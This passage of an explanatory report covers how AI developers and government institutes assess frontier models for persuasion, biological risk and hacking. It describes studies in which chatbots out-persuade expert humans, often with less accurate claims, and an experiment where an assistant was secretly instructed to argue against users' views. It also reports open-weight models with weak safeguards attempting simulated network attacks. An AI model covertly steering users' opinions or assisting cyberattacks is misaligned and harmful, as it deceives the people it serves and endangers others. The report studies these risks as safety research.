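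The company distinguishes the harm of being manipulated, where a person's reasoning is bypassed, from the harms that follow, such as financial loss or damage to democracy. Its framework covers only the harms that follow.

Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its capability level for manipulation or the alert threshold for that level. The model was more manipulative than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more so than earlier models. Google DeepMind called both the level and its assessment exploratory. The April 2026 version of its framework kept the level but did not include manipulation in the new, lower Tracked Capability Levels.

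In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described a way to test for manipulation that measures efficacy (whether a model's attempts work) separately from propensity (how often the model makes them). The AI safety group FAR.AI has studied propensity. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 almost always attempted persuasion on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. Newer GPT and Claude models did better, while Gemini got worse. These results do not contradict Google DeepMind's rating, because a model's willingness to argue for a conspiracy theory is weak evidence of whether anyone would believe it.

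None of Anthropic's four thresholds in 2026 covered persuasion, so no persuasion result could have led the company to flag a model.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Between December 2024 and May 2025, AISI and several universities ran a much larger study than OpenAI's. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

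The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, changed people's opinions by about 12 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the change remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but changes in post-training mattered more. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI dropped its persuasion category 19 days after the March version's date.

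Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. The best strategy was to tell the model to use plenty of facts and evidence, but this also made the most persuasive models less accurate. The share of accurate claims from the March version of GPT-4o fell from 78% under other instructions to 62%. The models did not seem to persuade by lying, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

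The study partly supports OpenAI's view that the problem is too big for one company's policy. The researchers made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o by having it generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn and choosing the most promising. But a modified GPT-4o chose the replies, so the result doesn't quite show what someone could do without a leading company's model.

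### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, including debaters and canvassers, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 2025 study made no such comparison. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

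| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

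Much of the models' advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the models only tied with the coached group. The result may therefore not carry over to spoken debate, where a model cannot deliver five times as many words in the same time. The participants were also poor judges of accuracy, as their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

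The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus after the conversation and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. That makes the model about three times as effective, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between the model and the canvassers is estimated much more precisely (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

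The researchers had chosen Opus 4.6 because it was consistently the most persuasive model in their earlier experiments. Its developer had no persuasion threshold.

The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

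### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these participants had agreed to a conversation that someone else had set up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with features like ChatGPT's and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some people to a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally.

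After eight weeks, the covert version had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their support by 21 points.

The 21 points measure how many more people took the chatbot's side on a yes-or-no version of the question, which is a different scale from the one AISI used. On the original five-point scale, which combined three questions, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points, or about 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale. That is close to what AISI found. The covert version moved them by about 1 point on the 0-to-100 scale.

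The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people because it raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics to the app after five weeks.

The rarity of covert arguments only partly explains their weaker effect. Even among people who received one, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

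The timing of the measurements favours the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some people had heard the covert arguments weeks earlier and may have moved back towards their original views. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, receiving a covert argument had an estimated effect about two-fifths as large as that of the open conversation. Fading may therefore explain some of the gap, though people with recent openings may differ from the rest.

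People who used the covert version were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed users harder might change more minds but lose more customers. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade.

### Whether outsiders were ahead

The outside researchers compared models with people and did not judge whether any model had reached a company's threshold, so they were neither ahead of nor behind the companies in the sense used for the other cases. OpenAI no longer had a persuasion threshold by the time they published. Google DeepMind's level concerns misuse in particular high-stakes situations, and a conversation about British policy or a £1 bonus does not represent those situations.

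Outside evaluators produced much stronger evidence than OpenAI had published with its Medium rating. Under the 2023 scale, a Medium model was about as persuasive as a conversation with a typical randomly assigned person. AISI tested almost exactly that comparison and found that the models moved people nearly three times as far as the human partners did, and were also more persuasive than experts.

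This does not automatically make them High, since a model could exceed the example for Medium and still fall short of a country-wide change agent. Swaying a whole country also requires an audience and its trust, which none of these experiments tested. The models were clearly not Critical, which would mean persuading "almost anyone" to act against their own interests. Of the people who had opposed the model's position, 48% ended up supporting it, and the most anyone had to sacrifice was part of a small bonus.

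Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework would have required the company to decide whether such a model was High risk for persuasion. A High rating would have blocked its release without adequate safeguards.

### From changed opinions to mass harm

The case for dropping persuasion is that a change of opinion in a paid study is a long way from thousands of deaths. The follow-up survey and the covert experiment both support this. If 5% of a country's voters had a conversation as persuasive as those in AISI's study, and 1.9 points of the effect remained months later, average opinion across the country would have moved by only about 0.1 points.

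But if the same conversations took place the day before a vote, before any of the 12.9-point shift had faded, average opinion would move by about 0.6 points. That could decide a very close election if opinions translated into votes, which these studies did not test. A political campaign or a scammer can also start the conversation, so it is only partly reassuring that people rarely talk politics with an ordinary assistant.

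OpenAI's definition of severe harm would exclude a manipulated election unless it led to mass injury or enormous economic damage. That is a reason to handle persuasion under a different policy, but the harm could still be large. The experiments are good evidence that the best models are more persuasive in text than professionals, but they provide little evidence so far that this has made mass manipulation easy.

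Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluators also measure how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use. Developers can do this more easily than outsiders because they hold the conversation records. Velez and colleagues cite figures published by Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote.

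## Developers that published little or no assessment

In mid-2025, several large developers had not published their own views of their models' hazards, so outsiders had nothing to agree or disagree with. In their June 2025 review of eight companies, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested any model for biological risk. xAI came closest. It wrote in a draft of its safety policy that it had "examined utilizing" four biology tests, but did not say whether it had run them.

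The four companies may have tested their models privately. Most of the public evidence about the Chinese models has since come from the British and American government institutes, which have studied hacking far more closely than biology.

### What the companies have published since

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what nine developers had published by 3 June 2026. The nine include the four companies from Epoch AI's count, as well as Z.ai, another Chinese developer.

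| Developer and model | Biological risk | Hacking | Automated AI research | Safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Test scores, no risk rating | Test scores, no risk rating | Nothing | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score, not presented as a risk assessment | Nothing | None |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None |
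| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None |

xAI's safety document for Grok 4.1 is dated 17 November 2025, five months after Epoch AI's count. It covers laboratory protocols, genetic cloning, hazardous chemistry and SecureBio's virology questions, and reports that Grok 4.1 did about as well as Grok 4. xAI used only the text questions from the virology test, which leaves out well over half of the full set. It also ran the tests itself, so the scores are not an outside view of either model. Because xAI did not say whether Grok 4.1 had reached a level of concern, there was no company verdict for anyone to dispute.

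Chinese companies may have had less reason to publish assessments. The Future of Life Institute notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, and that companies there tend to follow official guidance instead of making voluntary commitments. This explanation does not apply to Mistral, a European company that received the lowest overall score of the nine.

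Meta's practice changed quickly. Ho and Berg found its biological testing less thorough than that of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but by June 2026 Meta had published a long report on its Muse Spark model. Much like the precautionary flags of 2025, the report treated the model before safeguards as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons because Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack.

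### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American institute, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, comparing three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It found the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. That December it also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. All of these Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them.

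The table shows some of the scores CAISI published, as percentages. CVE-Bench and Cybench test hacking, and GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 86.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 78.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 81.3 |

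The Chinese models trailed at hacking but did at least as well as Opus 4 on the science questions in GPQA. Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 for biological risk, but GPQA tests general science and has little to do with making a weapon, so these scores are weak evidence that the Chinese models pose a similar risk.

DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the same pattern in April 2026. It solved an estimated 32% of CAISI's capture-the-flag tasks, against 71% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a set of difficult science problems, the three models scored within seven points of each other. CAISI (2026) combined its tests into an index on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 13 times as high. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

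CAISI's capability scores for DeepSeek and Kimi do not include a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI did put sensitive biology questions to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released on 16 June 2026. The model answered more of them than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says the test measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed but useless protocol would have counted against the model as much as a working one. The result is therefore evidence of weak safeguards, not of biological skill.

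### The tester's own interests

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it released its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings clearly showed that "American AI dominates" and why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI therefore has a reason to report a wide gap in ability between American and Chinese models and to emphasise rivals' weak safeguards.

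An exaggerated gap would be the more serious error for judging hazards, because it would make Chinese models look less dangerous than they are. There are still some reasons to trust the measurements. CAISI says it chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek also has an interest in the outcome, and on the tests it chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old.

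The best check on CAISI's finding is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AISI, which used a separate set of 70 hacking tasks and also found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6. The two institutes work together, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but their agreement would be hard to explain if CAISI had badly distorted its results. Z.ai had published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2 to compare with either institute's.

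### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes reported their joint results on 23 July, leaving four days to act on them before that date.

K3 was far behind the best American models at building exploits. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. K3 did not achieve full control with any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so with 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have been weaker at this than at other work because of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. That would make sense if the American models had refused to answer questions about hacking.

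K3 did better on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. AISI had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic was restricting that model to selected organisations. K3 was less reliable, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

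### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, Moonshot acted on the same concern. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33%.

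Moonshot evidently thought the hacking ability was dangerous enough to reduce, but not enough to keep the weights private. Most developers of open-weight models have publicly acknowledged less danger than that. The cut was small. It removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points by which the score would otherwise have risen, or about a sixth.

The cut may not last either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more *post-training*, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's skills. If Moonshot filtered only the data for that stage, whatever K3 had learned about hacking would still be in the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model further on hacking material, though this takes more effort than getting around a refusal.

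AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. This independent comparison supports Moonshot's high score, but measuring the effect of the filtering would require testing an unfiltered version too.

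### How long after the flags

Release dates and scores give a rough idea of how long open-weight models took to catch up with models that American developers had flagged or restricted.

| American model | Open-weight model with similar scores | What the tests measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, flagged for biology in May 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | General science | Days |
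| GPT-5, flagged for biology in August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall ability in five fields | 8 months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, flagged for hacking in February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos 5, restricted to vetted users in June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights released in November 2026 | Simulated network attacks | 5 months |

The hacking figures are the most useful because the tests resemble the danger for which models were flagged or restricted. In July, AISI put the overall lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but almost seven on The Last Ones, where it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. In December, AISI said the gap had "broadly held", even though the American models had made unusually large advances that spring.

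The biology figures are much less informative. By GPQA alone, the open-weight model R1-0528 had caught up with Opus 4 within days of Anthropic's flag. But it scored little more than half as much as Opus 4 on CVE-Bench, and Anthropic did not cite GPQA among the reasons for its decision. The eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 combines hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics, so it does not show how well either model would do at biological work that could be misused.

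### Why equal scores do not settle the matter

GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's tasks, but that does not establish that it crossed OpenAI's High threshold for hacking in June. OpenAI flagged GPT-5.3-Codex only as a precaution, and AISI's tasks were different from OpenAI's. The result shows at most that GLM-5.2 might warrant the same precaution, and OpenAI's own tests might still have placed it below the threshold.

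Models with similar scores can also have different abilities. ExploitBench awards partial credit for steps toward a working attack, so K3 scored 32% without completing one. Another model could get the same score by using about a third of the flaws to take full control and making no progress on the rest. That model would be much more useful to an attacker.

Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had no published policy by June 2026, so their models had no company threshold to cross. An outsider could apply OpenAI's or Anthropic's definition, but the institutes have not published a verdict of that kind on any of these models. The institutes have therefore been neither ahead of the developers nor behind them in judging models hazardous, with the partial exception of Moonshot's K3. Three months before Moonshot announced its cut, the institutes said publicly that K3 could attack a weakly defended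 network, although Moonshot may have been worried privately before then.

Scores can also understate the danger of an open-weight model. AISI did not try especially hard to get the best performance from GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4, and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. Both models are also cheap to run. One long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.6.

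The largest difference is what a developer can do after release. OpenAI could monitor the use of GPT-5.3-Codex and check users' identities, but Z.ai cannot do either for copies of GLM-5.2 running on other people's computers, and it cannot recall those copies.
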